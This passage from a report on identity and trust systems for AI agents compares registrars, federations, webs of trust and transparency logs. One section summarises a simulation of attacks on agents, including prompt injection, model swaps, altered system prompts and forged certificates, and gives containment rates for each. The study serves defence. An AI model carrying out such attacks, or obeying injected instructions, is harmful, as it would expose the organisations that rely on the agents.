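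The tiers measure how hard it would be to create many copies of an identity. They do not show who owns the device, and Drake deliberately allows agents to enrol without a human operator. In the $50,000 case, a hardware-backed identity could show that the invoice came from the same device as last month's. It would not help with a first invoice, because an attacker would need only one device, and a smart card costs far less than $50,000. Drake's design is better suited to stopping one person from flooding a service with fake accounts.

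### How much of the centre returns

Courtney and colleagues write that any organisation can run an ANS registrar. However, their architecture has one central registrar, and they list a market of interoperable registrars as future work. The documentation for GoDaddy's *ANS Registry Go SDK*, a developer kit, gives one address for the production registrar and one for the production log, and both belong to GoDaddy. An operator that uses this service today relies on a single company, much as it would with a central authority. The same company also keeps the log that is supposed to expose the registrar's mistakes.

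Once there are several registrars, relying parties will need to know whose identity certificates to accept. Courtney and colleagues propose a federation registry that would distribute the roots of all compliant registrars. They expect a standards body to govern the market, like the CA/Browser Forum, where browser makers and certificate authorities agree on rules for web certificates. They also plan a governance paper covering name allocation, fees, disputes and control of the root CA.

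This brings back a central authority, but with a smaller role than Visa's or Cloudflare's. It would decide which registrars to recognise, and few relying parties would accept certificates from a registrar it left out. It would not vet every agent, and it would not have to hand out names, because DNS does that. The LEI system already works in a similar way, with one foundation accrediting many issuers.

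A rule-setting body also needs a way to enforce its rules. On the web, browser makers do this. They can stop trusting a careless certificate authority, and they don't depend on selling certificates. Agents have no obvious equivalent, because any company can build its own client and choose which roots it trusts. Registrars are also paid by the operators they check, so they could win customers by being lenient. The basic ANS check leaves little room for this, because software checks whether the required value is at the domain. Leniency is easier when a registrar checks an applicant's organisation, because somebody has to judge documents.

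The Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts many open-source projects, took on ANS on 10 November 2026. A technical steering committee now governs the specification, which consists of seven documents, so GoDaddy no longer controls it alone. Eleven organisations back the project, and CircleID names Cisco, Cloudflare, DigiCert, Infoblox and Salesforce among them. The move does not create a second registrar, and governing a specification is different from deciding which registrars to trust.

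DNSid has become more commercial. Identity Digital, which runs domain registries, developed it in its Innovation Labs division. In July, *Vint Cerf wants to give AI agents an identity* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Cerf, who co-designed the internet's basic TCP/IP protocol, had joined the division's advisory council. According to CircleID, Identity Digital spun the work out in September as a company called Known.

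| | ANS version 2 | DNSid | Drake's registry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who signs for the agent | A registrar | The accountable organisation | A registrar |
| What the applicant must prove | Control of a domain | Control of the domains and keys in the record | Possession of a security device, except in the lowest tier |
| Who decides which signers count | A future standards body | Each relying party | A governance authority, for shared registries |
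| Internet-Draft | Version 01, expired 15 October 2026 | Version 01, current until 31 December 2026 | Version 03, expired 24 November 2026 |

An Internet-Draft is a working document that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force. It expires after six months unless a new version replaces it, so whether a draft is current or expired does not show whether the task force approved or rejected the idea. Work on ANS continues at the Linux Foundation, although the project's website still describes its specifications as drafts. At a June workshop in Geneva, Williams (2026) listed several more proposals for naming or finding agents through DNS.

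### The report of mock cryptography

CircleID also reports that a June 2026 review by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, found mock cryptography in ANS's reference implementation. Mock cryptography uses placeholders instead of real signatures or keys, so it can demonstrate the order of the steps but offers no protection.

The finding probably concerns an early prototype. InfoQ (2025) reported that ANS already had a prototype on GitHub that let agents register, renew and deactivate. Huang's slides on the website of the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, link to an ANS prototype in a personal GitHub account. GoDaddy's separate implementation came later. Ecosyste.ms (2026), an index of open-source software, dates it to 6 May 2026, about a month before the review.

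It's FOSS describes the project's current code as a full working system, with a registry, a log and a verifier that anyone can run. The project's website invites developers to register an agent on their own computer and verify the log's receipt. This suggests the old criticism no longer applies to the main code, but a working demonstration doesn't show that the code could withstand an attack.

### Who profits from the names

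GoDaddy sells domain names and certificates, and Identity Digital earns money from the registries it runs. Both would gain if every agent needed a name. CircleID raises this commercial interest as an objection to their proposals. *Birth certificates for AI agents* (2026), published in May by the trade publication Domain Name Wire, says that using DNS for agents' identity could help the domain business grow.

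The objection is stronger against DNSid than against ANS. A company that owns supplier.example can create subdomains such as invoices.supplier.example for free, and ANS works with them. DNSid allows them too, but Ihsanullah writes that its governance and privacy properties are strongest when each agent has a separately registered domain. If a domain cost $15 a year, a company with 1,000 agents would pay $15,000 a year.

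The proposals' supporters answer that DNS is already used everywhere and has established procedures for disputes. A new naming system would need its own institutions and would still have to connect agents to the companies people know by their domains. Ihsanullah adds that participation is voluntary. Supporters of ANS can also point out that competitors may run registrars and that GoDaddy has handed the specification to a neutral foundation. These are good reasons to use DNS, and openness should limit what any one registrar can charge. But the industry's shared interest remains, because a customer of any ANS registrar still has to register a domain with someone.

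Ihsanullah argues for separate domains because each one gives an agent its own administrative control and makes it harder for outsiders to connect the agent with its owner. A company might want to hide that connection for an agent that researches competitors' prices, but hiding it could be a drawback for an invoicing agent. Ihsanullah's example of a separate domain is billing-agent-acme.example, which is the sort of name an impostor would register. A customer who already knows acme-corp.example has more reason to trust billing-agent.acme-corp.example, because only someone who controls Acme's domain can create it. Acme could keep the separate domain and name acme-corp.example as the accountable organisation in the signed record, but customers would have to check that record to tell Acme's agent from a fake.

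## Organisations that vouch for their own agents and accept one another's

A company that already does business with Acme doesn't need a registrar to identify Acme's agents, because Acme can do that itself. Acme runs its own CA, signs credentials for its agents and gives the CA's public key to the partners it chooses, which then accept those agents. Its partners do the same for their own agents, so the organisations don't all have to trust a common root.

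According to the IETF draft *AuthZ Sharing for Agents* (2026), organisations typically run their own systems for identifying users and granting permissions, but existing standards don't fully cover how an agent from one organisation proves itself to another.

The best argument for this approach is that an organisation knows which agents it runs and when it retires one. In the $50,000 case, a registrar or card network would have to wait for the supplier to report the change. The supplier and its customer can also exchange CA keys when they sign their contract. If an attacker later registers a look-alike domain, the payment agent will reject the attacker's agent, because the supplier's CA never signed a certificate for it. To succeed, the attacker would have to interfere with the original exchange, for example by emailing the customer a false key in the supplier's name.

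The drawback is that the supplier vouches for its own agents and nobody independent has checked them, so a partner has no more reason to trust the credential than to trust the supplier.

### A CA may vouch only for its own organisation

The intruder who broke into DigiNotar could create a certificate for Google because browsers let any certificate authority on their list sign for any website. A company that accepted its partners' certificate authorities on the same terms would be exposed to the mistakes of the most careless partner.

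To prevent this, the relying party records each CA key under the name of one organisation. It rejects any certificate that names an organisation other than the CA's owner. An intruder who takes over a cleaning company's CA can create false agents for that company, but not for its customers or its bank.

In the earlier example of 150 authorities, the rule would cut the yearly chance that an attacker could impersonate the supplier through a breached CA from about 14% to 0.1%, because the attacker would have to breach the supplier's own CA.

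Nguyen and Husain (2026), in *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)*, argue that this rule removes the main security reason for having a root, which is to restrict each CA to its own organisation. They acknowledge that a root and its registration authorities also vet new members. Without them, each organisation has to vet its own partners.

### How a request crosses between two organisations

Nguyen and Husain's design handles a request from Organisation 1 to Organisation 2 as follows.

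1. Before any request, the two organisations exchange their CAs' public keys. They share nothing else.
2. Organisation 1's agent signs the request and attaches its certificate. The certificate gives the agent's identifier (a hash of its public key), its organisation and role, the CA that issued it and the dates between which it is valid.
3. Organisation 2 checks that the key behind the signature matches the identifier and that a partner's CA signed the certificate. It applies the own-organisation rule, checks the dates and makes sure that it has not revoked the agent or Organisation 1.
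4. Organisation 2 checks its own agent, which is about to answer. The agent must be running the approved model, tools and system prompt (its standing instructions).
5. While that agent works, Organisation 2 checks every database read and write. A request from outside may read records but never change them.
6. Organisation 2 enters each allowed action in a signed log.

Ordinary code makes all these checks outside the AI model, so nobody can talk the model into skipping them.

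Step 4 protects Organisation 2 if someone tampers with its own agent, but gives it no information about the model that sent the request. In the software that Nguyen and Husain have released, the caller's CA also lists the approved model, tools and prompt in the agent's credential, and the caller's computer sends a signed report of what is running. Organisation 2 compares the report with the list. The software does not use hardware evidence, so a compromised computer could send a false report. Nguyen and Husain did not measure how well this version works.

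### Fourteen attacks

Nguyen and Husain tested an earlier version in a simulation of eight organisations, modelled on universities. Each had five agents, for admissions, financial aid, student records, advising and contact with other organisations. Between them, the organisations used six frameworks for building agents.

The attacks involved only two of the eight organisations. Nguyen and Husain wrote 14 attacks in five wordings each and ran every wording three times on each of five models, for 75 trials per attack. A panel of five AI judges decided by majority vote whether the defences had contained the attack. The first runs had no added checks, and later runs added them one group at a time. This table gives the containment rate just before and just after the relevant group of checks was added.

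| Attack | Checks added | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| An outsider without credentials asks for a student's grades | Signature | 20% | 100% |
| An impostor uses a certificate from a CA outside the federation | Certificate | 56% | 100% |
| An agent uses an expired certificate | Certificate | 54% | 100% |
| A member's CA vouches for another organisation | Certificate | 75% | 100% |
| A revoked partner supplies content with a hidden instruction | Certificate | 37% | 93% |
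| An agent runs on a different model | Configuration | 0% | 100% |
| An agent uses a malicious copy of a tool | Configuration | 81% | 100% |
| An agent has an altered system prompt | Configuration | 27% | 100% |
| Someone resubmits a transfer approval | Permissions | 15% | 75% |
| One organisation tells another to change its records | Permissions | 16% | 71% |

Many attacks failed even without the checks because the models refused to cooperate. But when the approved model was swapped for another, the replacement did its job normally, so there was nothing suspicious to refuse. Only a comparison with the approved model caught the swap.

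The 93% success rate for the revoked partner understates how well the check worked. Five of the 75 trials counted as failures, but in four of them no judge had returned a verdict. However, the test assumed that the organisation had already revoked its partner, so it did not measure how soon anyone would notice a breach.

The permission checks worked less reliably because each depended on what the agent did. For example, the check for repeated transfers looked for a transaction number, which some models left out.

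The table omits four attacks because no check made a clear difference to them. Models already refused most requests from a malicious insider to export financial aid records in bulk. The checks did not target prompt injection or orders to an agent to extract another office's data. The containment rate for prompt injection went from 51% to 52%. The fourth attack was a request that combined private data from two offices. Some legitimate requests do the same, so the software let them all through and flagged them in the log for review.

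Across all 14 attacks, average containment was 43% with no checks. It rose to 49% with signatures, 61% when certificate checks were added, 76% with configuration checks as well and 84% with permission checks on top of those. The certificate checks, which include the own-organisation rule, account for 12 of the 41 percentage points gained. An organisation could also use the other checks with a central authority or a registrar.

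Agents completed 92% of ordinary tasks with the checks and 91% without them, and the checks took about 174 microseconds per request. The log revealed any change to an existing entry, but not the deletion of the latest entries.

### Limits of the test

All eight organisations ran in a single process on one computer. The software checked a request's certificate once, when the request entered the federation. When one organisation passed the request to another, the second checked only whether it had revoked the first, and then applied its own permission rules. So the test never ran the full certificate check from step 3 when a request passed between organisations.

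The five models tested (GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku, DeepSeek-Chat, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B) were small or old by late 2026. Newer models might refuse more of the attacks unaided, which would shrink the measured benefit. The certificate results should apply better to newer models, because code rejects an expired certificate whatever model the agent uses.

Four of the five judges were also models under test, so a model could grade its own work. The judges agreed on 96% of their votes, which reduces the concern but doesn't make them independent. Some early trials may also have been scored on empty replies after calls to the models failed.

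Containment of attacks that no check targeted varied by 10 to 25 points between runs, which Nguyen and Husain treat as noise. The own-organisation rule raised containment by 25 points, the top of that range, which would be weak evidence by itself. But the rule has a simple mechanism and stopped every attempt.

Nguyen and Husain tested the expired certificate, the cross-organisation certificate and the altered prompt only without checks and with the decisive check. They inferred the other values from how the checks work. Containment rose from 40% to 80% on the 11 attacks they ran in every configuration, so the inferred values make little difference to the overall gain. Both averages depend on which attacks the researchers chose, and neither is the probability that a real attack would fail.

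The simulation is good evidence that the checks are quick and catch the forgeries they target, but weaker evidence of how they would work among organisations that manage their own keys, make mistakes and have to tell one another about breaches. Nguyen and Husain call for larger trials among independently run organisations.

### How many agreements the members need

If all eight organisations exchange keys, each has seven partners. Multiplying eight by seven counts every pair twice, so they need 28 exchanges. In general, *n* organisations need

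*n*(*n* − 1)/2

exchanges. A thousand organisations would need 499,500.

Few networks are that dense. If each of the thousand companies had only 20 partners, they would need 1,000 × 20/2 = 10,000 exchanges, about as much work for each company as keeping a list of regular suppliers. Pairwise exchange is realistic between regular partners, but it doesn't help when an agent contacts a company for the first time, because neither side has the other's key.

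Companies also have to replace their CA keys from time to time. In the complete network of a thousand, a company that does so must inform 999 partners, each of which must check that the message is genuine.

A shared anchor, a body whose public key every member holds, reduces this work by signing a statement of each member's key. A thousand organisations then need only a thousand registrations, and a member with a new key has to inform only the anchor. Two members that have never dealt with each other can check each other's agents immediately.

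### How OpenID Federation builds a chain

OpenID Federation is a standard for running such an anchor. It comes from the OpenID Foundation, which publishes widely used standards for logging in to websites. The general version, by Hedberg, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *OpenID Federation 1.1*, works with any protocol. Suppose that the supplier and its customer both belong to a trade federation. The payment agent could check the invoicing agent with four signed statements:

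- *S*₀, by the invoicing agent about itself
- *S*₁, by the supplier about the invoicing agent
- *S*₂, by the anchor about the supplier
- *S*₃, by the anchor about itself.

Each statement contains its subject's public key. The payment agent starts at the invoicing agent's web address and downloads *S*₀, which names the supplier as the next party up. The supplier's own statement leads to the anchor in the same way. For each *j* from 0 to 2, the payment agent then checks that

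issuer(*S*ⱼ) = subject(*S*ⱼ₊₁)

and that the key in *S*ⱼ₊₁ verifies the signature on *S*ⱼ. It checks *S*₃ with the anchor's public key, which it must have obtained securely beforehand. Every statement has an expiry date, and the whole chain expires when the first of them does. Hedberg and colleagues define no separate way to revoke a statement, because they expect members to recheck chains often.

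A large federation can add intermediate bodies. In a worldwide federation, for example, the anchor could sign for national federations, which would sign for companies.

The own-organisation rule is optional here. In *S*₂, the anchor can limit the supplier to signing for names that end in .supplier.example, and every relying party must then reject any chain that breaks the limit. If neither the anchor nor an intermediate body sets such a limit, the supplier can also make statements about other names.

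This arrangement works less well for agents than for people. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) notes that older federations assume a person with a stable identity who logs in at a definite moment, under an existing relationship. An agent may create further agents on demand, and a single task can pass through four or five organisations. A supplier could handle short-lived agents by registering only its CA with the anchor and signing each agent's credential itself. But when a task has passed through several companies, the last one may not be able to reconstruct who authorised what. It also has to decide whether to believe an unfamiliar company's statement about an agent's role, because a shared anchor proves only that the company is a member.

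### Where organisations use it

OpenID Federation 1.0 became a final standard on 17 February 2026, after an OpenID Foundation vote with 85 in favour, none against and 20 abstentions. Version 1.1 followed in May and separated the general rules from those specific to logging in, without adding any functions. Just before version 1.0 became final, developers from nine countries met in Amsterdam and showed that their nine implementations worked together, according to the OpenID Foundation's *Nine countries prove OpenID Federation interoperability* (2026).

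Several governments have adopted the standard for people and services. *The Journey to OpenID Federation 1.0 and the Road Ahead* (Jones, De Marco and Hedberg, 2026) reports that Italy chose a draft version for its national login systems in 2022 and later chose the standard for its digital identity wallet. Sweden chose it for several national federations, including one in healthcare, and Australia chose it for sharing bank data. The paper lists AI agents only as a possible future use, and each new use needs its own detailed rules.

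The closest existing example of organisations vouching for their own users at this scale is eduGAIN, which connects research and education federations around the world. A university vouches for its staff and students, who can then log in to services elsewhere. The UK federation puts eduGAIN's size at more than 10,000 identity and service providers, which would need about 50 million agreements if each pair made its own. eduGAIN runs on an older standard, SAML, under which a federation's operator typically collects every member's details into one huge file and sends it to all of them each night. Jones and colleagues call this method brittle.

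eduGAIN began a pilot of OpenID Federation in July 2025, which GÉANT (2026), the European research network organisation behind eduGAIN, planned to run for 12 months. National federations from ten countries, including Australia, Canada and Germany, took part. GÉANT planned to analyse the results before deciding whether to build a permanent service.

The work is at an earlier stage for agents. The OpenID Foundation has invited companies to a 2026 industry summit to demonstrate that products from different vendors can secure agents within and across enterprises. The demonstration covers open identity standards in general.

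The standard has also needed a security correction. *Audience Injection* (2026) describes a flaw that University of Stuttgart researchers found while analysing OpenID Federation. When a party proves its identity, it signs a message that names the intended recipient. An attacker could manipulate that name to obtain a message addressed to somebody else, then use it to impersonate the sender. The researchers found the same weakness in other widely used login protocols and worked with standards bodies to correct them. In April, Jones and colleagues reported that the Stuttgart team had begun a second analysis, of the final standard.

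### What an anchor costs in independence

An anchor has much less to do than a central authority that approves every agent. If a thousand companies each run a thousand agents, the anchor vets the thousand companies, and they vouch for their own million agents. But the anchor still decides who may join. If it stops signing statements about a company, other members will reject that company's agents once their copies of its earlier statements expire, unless they have another way to check those agents.

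The anchor can also set rules for everyone below it. According to Jones and colleagues, policies higher in the chain override those lower down. For example, an operator can restrict which signature methods members use. In eduGAIN's pilot, GARR, the Italian research network, sets out a requirement that national federations publish policies for their members, including limits on the chains below them. A company that exchanges keys directly with a partner can negotiate these rules with that partner alone.

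The own-organisation rule does not protect members from the anchor. Everyone relies on the anchor to identify the supplier's key. If it listed an attacker's key instead, by mistake or after a breach, the attacker could create a false invoicing agent whose chain passed every signature check.

Members can limit this dependence. Hedberg and colleagues allow an organisation to join several federations, so losing one anchor need not cut it off from everyone. A company can also keep its most important partners' keys on file and use the anchor only for strangers. In the $50,000 case, the payment agent could accept only the key the supplier handed over with the contract, even if the anchor listed a different one. This keeps the benefit of direct exchange where the most money is at stake, but the company has to update those keys itself.

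Membership is also weak evidence that an organisation manages its agents well. Hedberg and colleagues write that security and reliability are largely outside the standard's scope. eduGAIN has the same problem with organisations that manage people's accounts. GÉANT's *eduGAIN The Next Generation* acknowledges that nobody verifies whether members implement the community's specifications correctly. According to DAASI International's *TIIME Unconference 2026* (2026), only about 20% of the organisations that vouch for users through eduGAIN are certified against any of the community's baseline standards.

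OpenID Federation allows for such evidence in the form of a "trust mark", a signed statement from an accredited body that a member meets a particular set of requirements. A customer could require its suppliers to hold a trust mark for how they issue credentials to agents, but somebody would first have to write the requirements and check the suppliers against them.

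## Peers who vouch for one another

A shared anchor helps companies that have never dealt with each other, but whoever runs it decides who may join. In a web of trust, the relying party depends on partners it already has. Suppose the customer in the $50,000 case has never dealt with the supplier, but its freight company has. The freight company can sign an endorsement of the supplier's invoicing agent, and the customer can check the signature because it already holds the freight company's key.

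In *Everyone Agrees Agent Identity Is the Problem. Nobody Agrees on the Solution*, The Nexus Guard argues for this approach on behalf of the Agent Identity Protocol, an open-source project. Company directories work only inside the company, but an agent may need to verify who published some research months later and on a different network. The Nexus Guard wants agents to verify one another without a shared authority and to extend trust gradually as they observe each other's behaviour. Companies would keep their directories for internal use.

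Nobody in a web of trust can reject an agent on everyone's behalf, and an agent with several endorsers still has others to vouch for it if one withdraws. Endorsers can also draw on experience that a registrar lacks. The attacker with the look-alike domain can pass a registrar's check within minutes, but the freight company has no reason to endorse a supplier it has never shipped for.

### Identifiers without a registry

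Endorsements must refer to a stable name. A decentralised identifier (DID) is a string that points to a short document containing the agent's public key and the addresses where others can reach it. In BIIA's *From public attestations to PKI, industry explores how to stop secret agents* (2026), the identity specialist Kaliya Young contrasts DIDs with phone numbers, domain names and Gmail addresses, which all depend on an organisation to manage them.

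In the simplest kind of DID, software derives the identifier from the public key, so anyone can confirm that the two match without consulting a registry. Other kinds keep the DID document on a website or blockchain and depend on that system staying available. An agent can usually move to a new hosting company and keep its DID, along with the endorsements that refer to it.

A DID lets a relying party recognise the same key holder next time, but one person can create a million DIDs.

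### Computing trust along a path

The web of trust began with PGP, an encryption program that Phil Zimmermann developed in the early 1990s. PGP users sign one another's keys to confirm who owns them. Hansen gives an example in *SKS Keyserver Network Under Attack*. Hansen and John Hawley have checked each other's keys in person, and Hawley and Peter Anvin have done the same. To find Anvin's key, Hansen picks the one that Hawley signed.

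PGP separates the validity of a key from trust in its owner. A key is valid if it belongs to the person it names, and its owner is trusted if the user relies on them to check other people's keys. The Linux Foundation's *PGP Web of Trust* explains that users decide for themselves whom to trust, either fully or marginally. PGP treats a key as valid once it has one signature from a fully trusted key owner or three from marginally trusted ones.

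Suppose the customer has two partners, the freight company and a warehouse, that know the supplier. If the customer fully trusts either partner, that partner's signature makes the supplier's key valid. If the customer trusts both only marginally, their two signatures are not enough.

A payment agent also needs to know how much to risk. One way to decide is to give each link a limit:

| From | To | Limit |
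|---|---|---|
| Customer | Freight company | $30,000 |
| Customer | Warehouse | $40,000 |
| Freight company | Supplier | $20,000 |
| Warehouse | Supplier | $30,000 |

A path can carry no more than its smallest limit. The path through the freight company has limits of $30,000 and $20,000, so it can carry $20,000. The path through the warehouse can carry $30,000. The paths share no links, so the customer can combine the two amounts to pay the $50,000 invoice. When paths do share links, software has to calculate the maximum flow, which is the largest total amount that can pass without exceeding any limit.

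### What happened to PGP

PGP users found one another's keys through key servers, public directories where anyone could upload a key. Hansen recalls that the designers feared governments would force operators to replace keys, so they made the servers copy from one another and never delete anything. A server that lost an entry would soon get it back.

Old entries piled up as a result. In *Dead Letters to Alice*, Leiding and Dähn (2016) tested 3.18 million email addresses from an October 2014 copy of the directory. They found that about 41% were unreachable and could confirm only 35% as still working.

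The design also let anyone attach signatures to anyone else's key. In June 2019, unknown attackers flooded the keys of Hansen and Daniel Kahn Gillmor, two well-known contributors to PGP software. Hansen's key ended up with almost 150,000 signatures, and Gillmor's *OpenPGP Certificate Flooding* reports about 55,000 on Gillmor's own. Processing such a key made GnuPG, a widely used free version of PGP, practically unusable. A check that normally takes less than a second of processor time took 145 seconds with Gillmor's key. Hansen warned that an attacker could flood a Linux vendor's key and stop its users from verifying updates. The servers could not delete the signatures, and no central body could order their operators to install new software.

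GnuPG deserved part of the blame. Neal (2019), a developer of the rival program Sequoia, found that Sequoia imported Hansen's flooded key in 5.1 seconds. But GnuPG's developers responded by making the program ignore, by default, other people's signatures on keys it downloaded from key servers, as Koch (2019) announced on 9 July in *GnuPG 2.2.17 released to mitigate attacks on keyservers*. A newer key server that both victims recommended did not distribute such signatures at all. Schwartz (2019), in *pacman-key*, objected that Arch Linux's package manager still needed the web of trust as a fallback.

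Koch, GnuPG's lead developer, had lost faith in the web of trust well before the attack. According to an earlier report, which a reader quoted in a comment on LWN's *OpenPGP certificate flooding* (2019), he objected that only experts understand it, that it doesn't scale, and that it publishes who has met whom. The last objection could matter even more for companies, because their agents' endorsements could reveal their suppliers and customers.

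The method has lasted longer where a community manages it. Debian, a free software project run by volunteers, uses a curated web of trust, which Wolf and González Quiroga describe in *Insights on the large-scale deployment of a curated Web-of-Trust*. They found that a central authority was incompatible with Debian's flat organisation, but that a fully decentralised web of trust was not enough by itself.

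A system for agents could prevent flooding by letting each agent choose which endorsements to publish. The agent could then also hide complaints.

### One attacker with many identities

Flooding makes a genuine key unusable. In a Sybil attack, an attacker instead has false identities endorse one another to make them look genuine. Drake's hardware registry addresses this threat. According to *Authcoin* (2016), it is surprisingly easy to connect large numbers of fake PGP keys so that they resemble a group of trustworthy users.

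Douceur's *The Sybil Attack* shows why peers without an authority struggle to stop one attacker from posing as many participants. They could test newcomers directly, for example by giving each one a puzzle that keeps an ordinary computer busy for a minute. But an attacker with ρ times an ordinary computer's power can still pass as ρ participants. Everyone must also take the test at the same time, or the attacker can reuse one computer for any number of identities.

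Peers could instead accept any newcomer for whom *q* accepted participants vouch. But an attacker who gets *q* identities accepted can use them to vouch for an unlimited number of others. To rule this out, Douceur requires *q* to exceed the number of faulty participants in the whole system. All participants would also need nearly equal computing power and have to test one another simultaneously. Douceur considers these conditions unrealistic in a large system and concludes that some authority has to certify that identities are distinct. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* points out that Douceur offers no method for the authority to ensure that they are.

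PGP's separation of validity from trust blocks the simplest version of the attack, because a fake identity's signature has no effect until the user chooses to trust that identity. But somebody has to make that choice for every endorser, and an agent that meets thousands of strangers would need software to do it.

### Limiting what passes between honest and fake participants

Fake identities can endorse one another freely, but they can reach honest participants only through links that honest participants have granted. *AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) uses this to limit how much money agents can lose to fakes. Earlier systems used the same idea against unwanted messages, false votes and marketplace fraud.

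Suppose an attacker does some genuine business with the freight company and the warehouse, and each grants it a limit of $10,000. The attacker then creates 1,000 fakes with million-dollar limits between them. Every path from the customer to a fake still has to cross one of the two $10,000 links. If *H* is the set of honest participants, *A* the attacker's identities and *c*(*i*, *j*) the limit that *i* grants *j*, then

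amount at risk ≤ Σ *c*(*i*, *j*), for all *i* in *H* and *j* in *A*

Here the sum is $10,000 + $10,000 = $20,000. The customer's software would reject a $50,000 invoice from a fake but could still pay the supplier. Another 9,000 fakes would not change the result. If the system admitted participants instead of payments, and each link could carry one admission, at most two fakes would get in.

AgentValve reserves capacity along the path when a payment goes through, so the fakes can't each collect $20,000 at once. If the payer reports a good result, the capacity becomes available again and the payer gains a direct link to the payee. A bad report removes the capacity permanently, and nobody compensates the payer.

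A malicious buyer could use up the limits between honest participants by paying honest sellers and falsely reporting bad results. AgentValve restricts each path to *h* links, and Zhang and colleagues prove that such a buyer can then destroy capacity worth at most *h* − 1 times what it has paid honest participants. With *h* = 6, payments of $1,000 could destroy up to $5,000 of capacity.

### When a new agent costs almost nothing

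The limit doesn't depend on the number of fakes, so free identities do no harm by themselves, but easily obtained links do. People often met in person before signing PGP keys, so an attacker had to put in time and risk exposure. An agent can do hundreds of small, honest jobs under different names, and other agents may endorse it automatically. With five links worth $10,000 each, the attacker could collect the full $50,000.

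Links must therefore cost more as their limits rise. AgentValve charges a new seller a non-refundable fee equal to its starting limit. After that, the limit rises only by as much as satisfied buyers have paid the seller. An attacker whose services cost little to provide could still build a high limit before cheating.

An honest operator may create an agent for one task and delete it an hour later, before it can earn any endorsements. Peers could endorse the operator instead, and the operator could sign credentials for its own agents, as in a federation.

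### Agent networks in use

Systems built on chains of endorsements are still tiny. The Agent Identity Protocol gives agents DIDs, lets them vouch for one another and scores their behaviour. In mid-2026 it had 19 registered agents, by The Nexus Guard's own count.

ERC-8004, a proposed standard for the Ethereum blockchain and compatible networks, is much larger. It is meant to help agents from different organisations find and trust one another, according to Ethereum's *ERC-8004*. Anyone can register an agent in its identity registry. Clients rate agents in a reputation registry, and a third registry would record independent checks of their work. The first two went live on Ethereum on 29 January 2026. Each identity is a transferable token, so a buyer could take over an agent's ratings along with its name.

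Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, collected every registration and rating on three blockchains up to 13 May 2026.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid description and a declared service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Reviewers flagged as possible Sybils | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
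| Rated agents with no feedback left after removing flagged reviewers | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of one rating | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

Only about 12,000 of the 173,473 registrations in the May figures looked like working agents. Zhang and colleagues put the number of registered identities above 550,000 by October, but judging by the May figures, most of these may be placeholders too.

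Xiong and colleagues flagged reviewers whose accounts got their first money from the same source. Shared funding doesn't prove fraud, since an exchange or a platform may fund many unrelated users. But the largest groups also gave long series of agents the same scores and labels, which looks automated. Among agents that also had other reviews, the flagged ratings raised the median score by 11 points on Ethereum and lowered it by 9 on BNB Smart Chain.

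At least 98.7% of ratings on each blockchain had neither a proof of payment nor a reference to a task, so they gave no evidence of a real transaction. ERC-8004 forbids owners from rating their own agents, but an owner can get around this by opening another account.

Buying a better average is also cheap. Suppose an agent has *n* ratings with an average of *m*, and its owner wants to reach a target *t* by adding ratings of 100. The owner needs

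*k* = *n*(*t* − *m*)/(100 − *t*)

of them, rounded up. To lift ten ratings from an average of 80 to 90 takes ten perfect scores, which would cost less than three cents on Base. The median agent needs only one. ERC-8004 doesn't even cap ratings at 100. Xiong and colleagues calculate that a single rating of about −155,000 would reduce the most-reviewed agent, with 1,552 ratings and an average of 99.9, to zero.

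ERC-8004's designers warn against using the raw average and expect relying parties to choose which reviewers to count. A customer could count only reviewers it knows or those its partners endorse. The registry would then supply the endorsements for a web of trust, but agents have so far recorded few. OB-David's *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?* found that, on Ethereum, about 95% of agents had no feedback by 9 June and agents rarely rated one another. The data exclude dealings outside the blockchain, and OB-David acknowledges that Ethereum's high fees may discourage people from recording them.

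### AgentValve on real transactions

Zhang and colleagues tested AgentValve on a graph of 1,055 participants they built from Ethereum transactions between January and August 2026. When they added up to 10,000 fake participants, the possible loss stayed at the limit. Under two simpler rules that based trust in an agent on its total positive feedback, the possible loss grew in proportion to the number of fakes. This was expected because it follows from the mathematics.

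Honest payments were less certain to go through. The median link could carry only about $12. In a sample of 100 payment requests, the graph lacked the capacity for 44, and AgentValve approved 50 at its most permissive setting. On a denser artificial graph of 8,192 participants, the same setting approved every request. The method could work in a busy market, but a new market has few links, so its participants would have to reject many honest strangers.

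The limit also applies only at a given moment. If a buyer doesn't notice a fraud before the reporting deadline, the capacity becomes available again and the attacker can use it for another theft.

AgentValve also needs a starting point, so it assumes a set of honest participants, called TrustRoots, that grant new sellers their first limits and let new buyers make a first payment. The customer with a freight company and a warehouse could start from its own partners, but a newcomer without partners depends on whoever chose the TrustRoots.

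## Public logs that expose bad vouching

In every model so far, relying parties have to trust somebody's judgment. Supporters of transparency logs accept this, but want every act of vouching to be public, so that if a registrar signs a false credential for the supplier's invoicing agent, the supplier can find it.

On this view, who vouches matters less than whether others can see what they signed. A website owner can't supervise every certificate authority that browsers trust, but if browsers reject unlogged certificates, the owner only has to search the logs for certificates issued in the site's name.

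### Certificate Transparency

The web adopted this idea after the DigiNotar breach, under the name Certificate Transparency. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, describes how it works.

1. Before issuing a certificate, the CA sends the log a precertificate, which is a signed preview. It includes the chain of certificates that leads up to a root.
2. The log checks that it accepts this root and returns a signed timestamp. The timestamp is a promise to add the entry within a fixed period, called the maximum merge delay.
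3. The CA puts the timestamp into the finished certificate. A browser checks the log's signature on it and can refuse a certificate that has none.
4. The log adds the entry to a Merkle tree, which condenses all the entries into a single hash. It then signs a "tree head" containing this hash, the number of entries and the time.
5. Monitors, which anyone can run, regularly download the latest tree head and all new entries. They search the entries for names they care about and check that the entries produce the hash in the tree head.

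The chain in step 1 shows which CA is responsible for each entry. It also prevents the kind of flooding that damaged PGP's key servers, because outsiders can't add entries without a certificate from an accepted CA. Laurie and colleagues treat a wrongly issued precertificate as seriously as a wrongly issued certificate, so a CA can't excuse one by saying it never issued the final certificate.

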